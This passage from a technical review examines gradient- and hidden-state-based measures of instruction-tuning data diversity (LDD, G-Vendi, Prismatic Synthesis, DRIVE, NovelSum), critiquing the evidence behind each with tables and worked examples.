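The gradient for B is thus a random projection of the full gradient, obtained by multiplying it by a random matrix. Backpropagation computes this projection directly, so the software never has to store the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient for W has 16.8 million entries, while the gradient for B has 32,768 with an adapter of rank 8. The projection compresses only the layer's input and leaves the gradient's other factor, the error vector, at full size.

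Wang and colleagues then use a second projection, with a sparse random matrix, to reduce the dimension of the combined gradients of all the layers, and scale the result to length one. The adapter is still at initialisation, so these are the gradients of the base model before any fine-tuning. TAGCOS, by contrast, collects gradients only after warm-up training.

### The correlation across nine datasets

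Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B, a model from early 2023, separately on each instruction dataset. The datasets included FLAN, a set of older language benchmarks converted into instructions; Dolly, written by a company's employees; Alpaca and UltraChat, generated by language models; and ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. The researchers took 50,000 examples from each dataset except Dolly and OASST2, which are smaller. The paper describes ten instruction datasets but reports the diversity results for nine.

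The measure of success was the win rate on AlpacaEval, the share of questions on which GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answer to one from davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between LDD and win rate were both −0.85, so datasets with more varied gradients tended to produce better models.

They also computed LDD from the average of Llama's final-layer hidden states, and from MPNet, an external encoder. Neither version was a useful predictor. The formula, datasets and trained models stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the representation better than the comparisons of BADGE or TAGCOS with their baselines.

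The MPNet comparison is flawed because MPNet embedded only the instructions, while the gradients also depend on the responses. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, share their instructions and differ in which model wrote the responses, so no encoder could separate them using the instructions alone. The result therefore doesn't show how well an external encoder would do if it read the whole example. Llama's hidden states are a fairer comparison, although their kernel used γ = 10 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues say the exact value isn't critical.

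The correlation is also imprecise because it was measured on only nine datasets. By the standard formula, a correlation of −0.85 on nine independent points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to −0.97. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the datasets share instructions and so aren't independent.

A bigger problem is that the datasets differ in more than diversity. Wang and colleagues found that LDD improved when a stronger model wrote the responses and when a language model rewrote the instructions to be more complex, and they suggest both as ways to make data more diverse. But a stronger model also writes better answers, which could raise the win rate even if diversity had no effect. Length could raise it too, since GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model trained on Alpaca gave answers of 91 tokens on average and won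 21% of comparisons, while the one trained on UltraChat gave answers of 215 tokens and won 64%. Nine datasets are too few to separate the effect of diversity from the effects of teacher quality and length.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from one dataset

Comparing subsets of the same dataset removes most differences in source and teacher. Wang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples, a fifth of the data, from Alpaca and from UltraChat. UltraChat is more diverse than Alpaca, which has a high LDD. The benchmark columns show average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual question answering and coding.

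| Selection | Alpaca: win rate (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Benchmarks | UltraChat: win rate (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 90 | 21.6 | 57 | 213 | 22.6 |
| DPP, normalised gradients | 26 | 104 | 21.7 | 58 | 217 | 23.3 |
| DPP, Llama hidden states | 21 | 92 | 22.5 | 53 | 204 | 23.3 |
| DPP, MPNet | 20 | 88 | 22.9 | 58 | 211 | 23.3 |
| DPP, unnormalised gradients | 8 | 34 | 22.7 | 54 | 197 | 22.7 |
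| Smallest gradients | 37 | 136 | 22.7 | 63 | 249 | 23.3 |
| Longest responses | 39 | 152 | 23.4 | 64 | 262 | 22.7 |
| DPP, normalised gradients plus response length | 41 | 150 | 23.5 | 64 | 273 | 22.6 |
| Full dataset | 21 | 91 | 23.0 | 64 | 215 | 22.9 |

On Alpaca, normalised gradients beat hidden states by five points of win rate and random selection by eight. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each win rate has a sampling error of about a point and a half, not counting variation between training runs. The lead over random selection is probably real, but the lead over hidden states is less certain. Gradients also beat hidden states at other subset sizes on Alpaca and Dolly, so that lead is less likely to be a fluke.

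The advantage didn't extend to the benchmarks, where normalised gradients had the lowest average score of the DPP selections on Alpaca. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, the model trained on the gradient selection scored 28.8, compared with 32.3 for random selection and 39.1 for MPNet. The evidence that selecting by gradients gives better data therefore comes from a single measure, which rewards long answers.

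Part of the gain seems to come from longer answers. Wang and colleagues also consider a length-adjusted win rate, which divides the win rate by the average length of the model's answers. Applied to these figures, the adjustment reduces the relative lead of gradients over hidden states from about 24% to about 10%. The correction is crude and can reward short answers. For example, it puts even the model trained on the unnormalised selection ahead of the one trained on a random selection.

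Picking the examples with the longest responses, a much simpler rule, did better than any of the representations alone. It raised the win rate on Alpaca to 39%, more than double that of random selection, and matched the full dataset on UltraChat. Adding gradient diversity with a small weight raised the Alpaca win rate to 41% and left the UltraChat win rate at 64%. Diversity may still matter, but its effect on this test was small compared with that of response length.

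On UltraChat the representations barely differed, and random selection did about as well as the best of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that curators can prune redundant datasets more heavily, and that random selection after basic deduplication may be enough for diverse ones. Curators could reasonably use LDD to decide in advance whether a compute-intensive selection method is worth running. But the main contrast is between two datasets that also differ greatly in response length.

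### Why short responses have large gradients

The model trained on the unnormalised selection gave answers of only 34 tokens, which suggests that the method had picked mostly short responses. In early trials, Wang and colleagues had also found that methods like BADGE favored short responses or large gradients.

This happens because an example's gradient is the mean of its tokens' gradients. In the simple model that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) sketch in *LESS*, each token's gradient is a part common to the whole response plus independent noise. As the response gets longer, the noise cancels and the common part remains. If the common part has a squared length of 1 and the noise on each token has a squared length of 100, the average gradient has an expected squared length of 1 + 100/10 = 11 for a 10-token response and 1 + 100/400 = 1.25 for a 400-token response. Xia and colleagues doubt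 that real text fits this model, because the tokens of a response are related to each other. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that gradient length falls roughly as 1/log T for a response of T tokens. It suggests another cause, that longer responses contain a larger share of tokens that contribute little to the gradient.

*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked Llama 2 7B over two passes through 10,000 training examples and found that response length and gradient length stayed negatively correlated across the checkpoints.

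In a DPP, this gives short responses a large advantage. With γ = 0.01, the value for unnormalised gradients, two gradients of length 10 at right angles have a squared distance of 200 and a determinant of 0.98. Two gradients of length 1 at the same angle have a squared distance of 2 and a determinant of 0.04, so the first pair counts as about 25 times more diverse.

Normalising every gradient to length one removes this advantage. Xia and colleagues tested the change on the related problem of choosing data for a known task. For a set of hard reasoning questions, selecting with raw gradients gave examples averaging 19 tokens and an accuracy of 37.4%, below the 38.9% from random selection. Selecting with normalised gradients gave examples averaging 101 tokens and an accuracy of 41.5%. Later methods also normalise gradients, including Jung and colleagues' G-Vendi and *LESSER* (2026), which gives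 sequence length as a reason.

Normalising the gradient corrects its length but leaves the noise in its direction. In Xia and colleagues' simple model, the gradients of two responses with the same common direction would have a cosine of about 0.09 if each response had 10 tokens, and 0.8 if each had 400. A diversity measure could therefore count the noise in short responses as variety. The Alpaca result shows no sign of this, since the model trained on the normalised selection gave slightly longer answers than the one trained on random data.

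The table also reports 37% on Alpaca for selecting the examples with the smallest gradients. Small gradients tend to come from long responses, so this rule may mostly be selecting for length.

### A retest on hidden states

Later work appears not to have repeated the correlation test with gradients. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, retested the log determinant on the final-layer hidden states of the model being trained. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, most drawn from one pool by different selection rules. This controls for size and source much better than comparing nine unrelated datasets does.

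The average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance was 0.68, and 0.60 on 25 datasets with Qwen2.5 7B. The correlations are positive because Yang and colleagues report the log determinant itself, which rises with diversity. Hidden states had some predictive value here, although Wang and colleagues found them of no use. The two studies used different models, datasets and kernels, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

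Yang and colleagues used plain cosine similarity as the kernel. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so with this kernel the determinant for 10,000 examples should be exactly zero. The finite values they report imply some adjustment beyond the plain formula. The determinant also works badly for datasets with exact copies. In their results, a dataset of 5,000 different examples, each appearing twice, scored minus infinity, and so did one example repeated 10,000 times.

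The per-example log determinant is still used to summarize embeddings. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes it, computed without a reference set, among seven diversity measures for pretraining data.

### DRIVE: the determinant as a training weight

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, use a determinant to weight examples during fine-tuning instead of selecting them beforehand. Their aim is to learn a new task while limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. At each step, DRIVE chooses weights wᵢ that balance several terms, one of which rewards diversity:

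log det Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

For language models, xᵢ is a hidden state from the final block of the current model, minus the average hidden state. DRIVE therefore computes its determinant from hidden states rather than gradients.

The matrix in this formula is a covariance matrix, with one row per feature instead of one per example. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the weighted kernel matrix, so its determinant measures the same kind of volume. But here the problem is too few examples instead of too many, because a training batch has far fewer examples than a hidden state has entries. To compensate, Liu and colleagues project the hidden states to 128 numbers, pool each batch with the 128 most recent examples, and add a small constant to the diagonal.

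The gain from raising one example's weight is xᵢᵀ M⁻¹ xᵢ, where M is the covariance matrix. This gain is large when the other examples cover the directions in xᵢ poorly. The formula varies smoothly with the weights, so DRIVE can balance diversity against its other terms without a separate selection stage. The model's error affects only those other terms, which use the loss on each example.

Liu and colleagues tested the diversity term by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. Without the term, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 77.0% to 74.8%, and the average on general abilities fell from 57.5% to 56.2%. Replacing the determinant with seven balanced clusters also gave 74.8% on GSM8K. The determinant therefore did better than clusters on GSM8K, but these tests don't compare hidden states with gradients.

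## G-Vendi: entropy of gradients tested over 300 training runs

The nine datasets in the LDD study differed in source and teacher as well as in diversity. Jung and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) generated the training data themselves and drew 300 subsets from it. They scored each subset with G-Vendi, the Vendi score of its gradients, trained a model on each one, and checked whether higher scores went with better results on unfamiliar benchmarks.

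### From gradients to a score

Jung and colleagues compute G-Vendi in four steps:

1. For each example, with input x and response y, take the gradient of the loss −log P(y | x) over all the weights of a proxy model, and scale it to length one.
2. Shorten the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection, using a matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1.
3. Stack the n shortened gradients as the rows of a table G and form the covariance matrix GᵀG / n.
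4. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix and take the exponential of their entropy, as for any Vendi score.

The proxy is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model with half a billion weights. It needs no warm-up training and, unlike the model in the LDD method, no adapter.

The third step keeps the computation manageable. The kernel matrix for 100,000 examples has ten billion entries, while the covariance matrix has about a million regardless of dataset size. As in DRIVE, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so they give the same score.

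Reducing the gradients to 1,024 numbers seems to lose little. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used *Spokes*, a method for choosing pretraining data with a high G-Vendi, to select half of 200,000 documents at different projection lengths. The selections made with 1,024 and 17,920 numbers shared 95.5% of their documents.

The projection caps G-Vendi at 1,024, because a matrix with 1,024 rows has at most 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues. Jung and colleagues call the score unbounded, though.

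The score can also be far below the number of directions in the data. Suppose half of every gradient's squared length lies along one direction shared by all the examples, and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 other directions. One eigenvalue is then about 0.5 and the others are about 0.0005 each. This gives a G-Vendi of about 63, which doesn't mean the dataset contains 63 kinds of example.

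Larger samples from the same source tend to score higher. Friedman and Dieng explain that a sample's entropy underestimates the source's on average, by an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. G-Vendi scores are therefore safest to compare only between datasets of equal size.

### Opposite gradients score as duplicates

The Vendi score ignores sign, so two exactly opposite gradients have a G-Vendi of 1, the same as two identical gradients. The mean pairwise cosine distance (one minus the cosine, averaged over all pairs) of the two opposite gradients, however, is 2, the highest possible value.

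Contradictory data can produce such a pair. Suppose a dataset contains the same question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. The hidden state is the same both times and the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the last-layer gradients are exact opposites. Their Vendi score is the same as if the two answers had been identical.

| Set of gradients | Vendi score | Mean pairwise cosine distance |
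|---|---|---|
| Two identical | 1 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular | 2 | 1 |
| Two opposite | 1 | 2 |
| 50 in one direction, 50 in the opposite direction | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100, all perpendicular to each other | 100 | 1 |

Mean distance has a different weakness. In the last two rows, it is slightly higher for the hundred gradients on a single axis than for the hundred perpendicular ones, because the mean distance for a set of a given size depends only on the length of the average gradient. It is high whenever the gradients cancel out, whether they point in opposite directions along one axis or vary in every direction.

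Cancellation is the right thing to measure for some purposes. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) uses the spread of gradients around their mean to find groups of examples whose joint effect differs from their separate effects. Neither measure is ideal when the goal is to cover unknown test questions, because an example that cancels another's effect doesn't duplicate it but doesn't add to what the dataset covers either.

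### 300 subsets from two synthetic pools

Jung and colleagues studied mathematics and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a pool of 1.5 million examples for each task by showing Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct five examples at a time and asking for new ones. The first examples came from the datasets GSM8K and MATH for mathematics and WANLI for inference. The same model wrote the solutions and labels, so every example in a pool came from the same process.

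Random subsets of one pool all have about the same diversity, so the team also sampled in ways designed to vary it. For high diversity, they clustered the pool and sampled evenly from the clusters, which draws more from sparse clusters than random sampling would. For low diversity, they started with a few random examples and repeatedly added others that closely resembled one already chosen. They ran both procedures on gradients and on embeddings, and mixed pairs of subsets to get intermediate levels of diversity. The subsets had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for mathematics, and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference.

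They trained Llama-3.2-1B (2024) for mathematics and DeBERTa-v3-large (2021) for inference. Each task had seven test benchmarks that had not served as seed data. On each benchmark, they divided the model's accuracy by that of the same model trained on the whole pool, and they averaged the seven ratios. This gives more weight to gains on hard benchmarks. If the model trained on the whole pool scores 15% on one test and 90% on another, a gain of three percentage points adds 0.20 to the first ratio and 0.03 to the second.

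### Correlations with performance

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the subsets by diversity with their order by performance.

| Measure | Mathematics, unseen benchmarks | Inference, unseen benchmarks | Mathematics, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Skill-set entropy | 0.812 | – | 0.695 |
| Embedding Vendi | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
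| Mean embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | −0.341 |

The paper describes these as results for subsets of 100,000 examples, although it lists no inference subsets of that size.

The comparison with embedding Vendi is the most useful, because the two measures differ only in the vectors they use. Embedding Vendi's encoder has 14 times as many weights as the gradient proxy, but its correlation is about 0.15 lower on mathematics and only 0.05 lower on inference. If the 300 subsets were spread evenly over the five combinations of task and size, there would be about 60 per correlation. The 95% intervals for mathematics would then run from about 0.84 to 0.94 for G-Vendi and from 0.62 to 0.85 for embedding Vendi, so they would barely overlap. The intervals for inference would overlap heavily. The advantage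 of gradients therefore looks fairly secure on mathematics but uncertain on inference.

Skill-set entropy came closest to G-Vendi on mathematics. It uses a list of mathematical skills that earlier researchers extracted with GPT-4, and has a 72-billion-parameter model tag each problem with the skills needed to solve it. G-Vendi did better with a model less than a hundredth the size and no list of skills.

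The link is weaker in-distribution, on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the datasets that seeded the pool. On these tests, subset size mattered more than diversity. Models trained on subsets of 100,000 examples did worse when G-Vendi was below about 40, but above that level higher scores did not reliably help. On the unseen benchmarks, however, a diverse subset of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse one of 100,000. This fits the hypothesis that varied gradients help by covering unfamiliar questions, since even a fairly narrow subset may cover tests that resemble the seed data.

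### What the design can and can't establish

Drawing every subset from one pool is much better than comparing unrelated datasets, because the source and the teacher stay the same. But the subsets still favor some measures over others, because the team deliberately built them to have high or low gradient and embedding diversity and didn't do the same for 2-grams or skills. A measure that varies less across the subsets will usually show a lower correlation, even if it matters just as much. The comparison between gradients and embeddings is fairer, since the team sampled in both spaces. Repeating the analysis on only the subsets built from embeddings would show whether gradients still predict better when they aren't used to build the data.

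The shared pool also holds quality fixed only on average. The generating model probably makes more mistakes on some kinds of problem than on others, and a narrow subset may contain mostly easy problems or mostly hard ones. The perplexity results suggest that the subsets did differ in ways other than diversity. Average perplexity scores each example separately, so it doesn't measure how varied a set is, yet models trained on subsets with lower perplexity tended to do better on mathematics and worse on inference.

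Jung and colleagues warn that the strong correlation appears only when data quality is carefully controlled, and that G-Vendi alone can't compare datasets produced by different processes. The formula has no term for correctness, so a varied set of wrong answers could raise the score. The study therefore doesn't cover the case of a curator choosing between two downloaded datasets.

Diversity measures that don't use gradients can also correlate highly with performance in this kind of experiment. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.973 between one such measure and the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B. The result comes from only seven synthetic datasets, which differed in how much of the GSM8K training set went into the seed data. When a single generator produces all the data and the experimenter varies how broad that data is, several measures may track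 performance well.

The gradients in the main study also came from a Qwen model, while the models being trained were a Llama and a DeBERTa. The correlation is therefore evidence for using gradients, but not specifically those of the model being trained. Results were broadly similar with other proxy models and other trained models.

### Varied reasoning against varied topics

To find out what G-Vendi responds to, Jung and colleagues generated two more sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt combined a few seed problems, given as examples, with a persona, a short description of a person to write the problem for. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, so it had varied patterns of reasoning but a narrow range of topics and phrasing. DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so its topics and phrasing were varied but its range of reasoning patterns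 was narrow.

| Dataset | Examples | Performance on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.77 | 63.22 | 22.03 |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.15 | 51.94 | 24.49 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.48 | 103.63 | 30.79 |
| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.14 | about 88 | 31.16 |

G-Vendi and embedding Vendi rank the datasets in opposite orders, and the G-Vendi ranking matches the ranking by performance. At 10,000 examples, the performance gap is more than 16 points, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 8.0 over five runs. At 50,000 examples, the two embedding scores differ by less than one standard deviation, so embedding Vendi barely distinguishes the datasets at that size.

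DiverseReason also did better with 10,000 examples than DiversePersona with 50,000. This is good evidence that extra topics and characters do little to improve performance in mathematics once the underlying problems repeat.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the measures themselves because it has only two datasets to rank, and a measure unrelated to performance would rank them correctly half the time. The experiment also changed the number of human-written seed problems a hundredfold, so someone who knew that number could have predicted the better dataset without computing any gradients. The experiment is mainly useful because it creates a known difference in reasoning and shows that G-Vendi detects it while the embedding score does not.

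### What neighbours in gradient space have in common

Jung and colleagues also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual problems. In one problem, Jenny has 6 Pokemon cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the solver has to find the total. The nearest problem by embedding is also about people collecting Pokemon cards, but it ends by dividing one collection among four siblings. In the nearest problem by gradient, Levi has 5 lemons, Jayden has 6 more than Levi, two more people have multiples of earlier amounts, and the solver again has to find the total. This problem is solved the same way as the original, by working out each amount from an earlier one and adding them all up.

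However, the solutions to the card and lemon problems also share wording. Both open with "To solve the problem step by step, we start with", while the solution to the embedding neighbour opens differently. In all three such comparisons in the paper, the gradient neighbour's solution opens much more like the original's than the embedding neighbour's does.

Since the loss covers only the response, stock phrases in the solutions directly affect the gradients. The generating model may use similar phrases when it uses similar methods, so the examples can't show whether the gradients reflect wording or reasoning. Rewriting all the solutions in a different style and looking up the neighbours again would help to separate the two.

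The inference examples raise a similar doubt. The paper shows four clusters of three examples each, and the team interprets the examples in each cluster as sharing a pattern of reasoning, such as inferring membership of a group. All twelve examples have the label "entailment". The whole response in this task is one of three labels, so the label largely determines the prediction error and, through it, the gradient. On inference data, G-Vendi may therefore partly measure how balanced the labels are. The team chose these clusters because they were easy to interpret, and says that many others were not.

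### Prismatic Synthesis

Prismatic Synthesis generates new data where the existing gradients are sparse. It starts from a seed dataset and repeats three steps. First, it clusters the gradients of the current pool with k-means, using one cluster for every hundred examples. Next, a language model writes new problems based on five examples from the pool. The method then assigns each new problem to a cluster and keeps it only if that cluster is in the smaller half of the clusters. The clusters change as the pool grows, so the kinds of problem the method accepts also change.

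Jung and colleagues used this method to build two datasets. For PrismMath, they began with about 94,000 problems, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write new ones, and had the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solve each one three times. They kept a problem if at least two answers agreed and removed any that matched a test question, which left a million problems. PrismNLI has 515,000 inference examples, which they filtered in a similar way.

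A 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on PrismMath averaged 75.25 over seven mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on outputs from the 671-billion-weight R1 model, averaged 72.80. The PrismMath model beat it on six of the seven benchmarks, but had the highest score of all the models compared on only four. Some of the gaps were small, such as 57.08 against 54.66 on the 2024 AIME competition, where each score had a standard error of about 1.9.

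| Comparison | Result | What changed besides the diversification |
|---|---|---|
| PrismMath-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.25 and 72.80 | Problems, teacher and filtering; the size of the second dataset is unknown |
| PrismMath-7B and OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 75.25 and 71.14 | Teacher, filtering and data size |
| PrismNLI and a mixture of WANLI, MNLI and SNLI | 74.28 and 66.18 | Generator, and 515,000 examples instead of 943,000 |
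| Prismatic Synthesis and two other ways to generate mathematics problems | The other two levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 examples | Mainly the method of generating and selecting problems |

The first three comparisons show that the whole recipe works well, even with a smaller teacher, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from varied gradients. The smaller teacher is also not fully independent of the larger one, since it was trained on R1's outputs too.

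The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of diversification. It compares Prismatic Synthesis with plain generation from five examples and with generation using personas, both up to 100,000 problems. Personas gave the best results below 5,000 problems, but their advantage then disappeared and performance ended up at the level of plain generation. Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. There is no comparison beyond 100,000 problems because only Prismatic Synthesis was scaled to a million.

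None of these comparisons tests gradients against another representation. Such a test could keep the generator, filter and selection rule of Prismatic Synthesis but accept new problems from sparse clusters of embeddings instead of gradients. If this version did equally well, the gain would come from filling sparse regions in general, and the extra computation for gradients would be hard to justify.

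### What happens at the highest scores

Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the correlation study on language models. In the closest test, *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on subsets of ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the main comparison, every subset had a tenth of the images and every run used the same amount of computation. They took normalised gradients from the last layer only, whereas G-Vendi starts from the gradient of the whole model.

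Their main advance was to optimise the Vendi score directly with a greedy algorithm, which they made about 35,000 times faster on average by updating the eigenvalues more efficiently. This let them reach much higher scores than the clustering procedure of Jung and colleagues, which did not search for the maximum. Accuracy rose with the Vendi score at moderate scores, as in the language study, but fell at high scores, and the overall correlation was poor. The pattern remained even when every subset had the same number of images from each class.

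A likely reason is that the Vendi score rises most when a new example is unlike any already chosen, and in a large photograph collection such images include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Facility location, the function behind CRAIG, is higher when a subset represents the full dataset well, so an isolated, unusual example adds little. It predicted accuracy much better than the Vendi score did when both were computed from the same gradients. Bilmes is also a co-author of CRAIG, so a test by a team with no connection to either method would be useful.

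The result suggests that G-Vendi is more reliable for spotting a redundant dataset than as a quantity to maximise. Prismatic Synthesis avoids the most extreme form of this problem because it favours sparse clusters without seeking the highest possible score. The result doesn't refute the language study, though. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, a setting where Jung and colleagues also found a weaker link. Their pools also came from one generator and probably contained fewer extreme outliers than a photograph collection.

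Lee and colleagues did maximise G-Vendi on text, though their work is not independent, because Yejin Choi is an author of both papers, and it concerns pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They gave every document a weight, adjusted the weights to raise the score, and kept the documents with the largest weights. On 500,000 documents from DCLM, a web corpus, this raised G-Vendi by 489, from 315 for a random sample to around 800 out of a possible 1,024. Removing near-duplicates by embedding raised it by only 7.

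The large rise in diversity brought only a small gain in performance. The team trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. Models trained on the diverse half of DCLM averaged 52.9, against 52.5 for random documents. On FineWeb, a less heavily filtered corpus, the averages were 45.6 and 45.1. Individual FineWeb scores changed by as much as seven points, with BoolQ falling from 64.1 to 57.5 and CommonsenseQA rising from 37.2 to 44.1, so a difference of half a point in the average could easily be chance.

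Adding a quality score to the objective helped more. The combined selection reached 54.0 on DCLM and 46.5 on FineWeb, compared with 53.0 and 44.6 for selecting by quality alone. Its documents had lower quality scores on average, so the quality score alone did not capture everything that made documents useful. This agrees with the warning from Jung and colleagues about controlling for quality, since gradient diversity clearly improved the results only when another measure kept poor documents out.

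## NovelSum: diversity in the trained model's own hidden states

Jung and colleagues applied the Vendi formula to both gradients and an external encoder's embeddings, and the gradients did better. Yang and colleagues instead used hidden states throughout and looked for a better formula for turning them into one number. Their formula, NovelSum, had a correlation of 0.97 with the performance of fine-tuned models, higher than that of any of the eleven older metrics they tested.

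### How NovelSum scores a dataset

NovelSum gives each example a novelty, which depends on its distances to the other examples in the dataset, and adds the novelties together. The novelty of an example x takes three steps:

1. Take the cosine distance d(x, y) between x and every other example y.
2. Multiply each distance by √σ(y), where σ(y) is a density factor. To get it, find y's ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool that the dataset came from, add up their distances to y, and take the inverse. The factor is large where the pool is crowded.
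3. Rank the other examples from nearest to farthest, divide each stretched distance by its rank, and add up the results.

In symbols,

v(x) = Σ (1 / rank of y) · √σ(y) · d(x, y),

with the sum running over every y other than x. The general formula raises the rank weight to a power α and the density factor to a power β. Yang and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0.5.

The rank weights stop distant pairs from dominating the score. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the nearest 75 neighbours carry about half of the total weight. The density factor makes distances count for more where examples are close together in hidden-state space. Yang and colleagues argue that mathematics and code problems need this adjustment because they lie close together even when each one teaches something new. Their evidence is indirect, since they show only that the factor improves the score's correlation with performance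 on general chat benchmarks.

### A dataset of three examples

Suppose a dataset contains two mathematics problems, A and B, from a crowded part of the pool, and a request for a poem, C, from a sparse part. The cosine distances are 0.2 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 1.0 between B and C. A and B each lie at an average distance of 0.1 from their ten nearest neighbours, so for each the ten distances sum to 1 and √σ is 1. For C the average is 0.4, so the sum is 4 and √σ is 0.5.

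| Example | Nearest other example | Second nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | C: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.2 | 0.40 |
| B | A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | C: 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | A: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | B: 1.0 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1.30 |

The NovelSum is 2.15. The stretched distance is 0.4 from A to C but 0.8 from C to A, because it uses the density factor of the example it is measured to. If B were an exact copy of A, the novelties would be 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, and the total would fall to 1.6, because A and B would each rank the other first, at a distance of zero, and C second.

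Mean pairwise distance can miss this kind of redundancy completely. For example, it is 2/3 both for a set of two perpendicular vectors that each appear twice and for a set of four vectors that all have a cosine of 1/3 with each other. With every density factor equal to 1, NovelSum is 3.33 for the first set and 4.89 for the second. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 3.46 for the second.

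### Datasets from one pool

Yang and colleagues built their pool from WizardLM (complex instructions written by a language model), ShareGPT and UltraChat. After they removed short and mostly non-English examples, about 396,000 remained. They then put together 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using these selection rules:

- Random selection.
- K-means, which takes equal numbers from each cluster.
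- K-Center-Greedy, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen.
- Repr Filter, which accepts a random example only if it is not too similar to any already chosen.
- QDIT, which maximises facility location, the function behind CRAIG.
- Farthest, which takes the examples with the greatest total distance to all the others.

To get datasets with low diversity, they also took between 1 and 5,000 different examples and copied them until each dataset had 10,000. Five more datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which are not in the pool, each came from a single source.

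They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model, on each dataset. They measured performance by adding standardised scores from MT-bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval. GPT-4 judged both. They used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, so one of the main doubts about the LDD study doesn't apply here. A second run used Qwen2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

The 53 datasets are less independent than their number suggests. They come from about 20 recipes, most of them repeated three times, and nearly half of the datasets contain copied examples. The runs that Yang and colleagues list in an earlier version of the paper add up to 53 only if you count three from a selection method based on NovelSum itself. Yang and colleagues say they left those three out of the correlations.

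### How well each metric predicted performance

Each figure in the table is the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance.

| Metric | What it measures | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of different words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | Variety of words, adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Facility location | How well the dataset represents the pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
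| Partition entropy | How evenly the dataset covers clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Log determinant | Volume that the vectors span | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance to the closest example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise distance, cosine | Average distance between all pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise distance, Euclidean | Average distance between all pairs | 0.81 | 0.51 |
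| Cluster inertia | Spread around cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Average spread along each coordinate | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NovelSum | Weighted, density-adjusted distance | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The two lexical metrics were not useful because good and bad datasets had similar vocabularies. The distance and distribution metrics all did much better on LLaMA, but several did far worse on Qwen. Only NovelSum reached 0.9 on both models.

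The 0.97 correlation is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best result among the settings Yang and colleagues tried on the same datasets. With β at 0.4 or 0.6 the LLaMA correlation was 0.94, and with β at 1 it was 0.76. The Qwen correlation was more sensitive to β, falling from 0.91 at 0.6 to 0.69 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1. The Qwen result of 0.90 used the same settings as the LLaMA run, so it is a better guide to how the metric would perform elsewhere.

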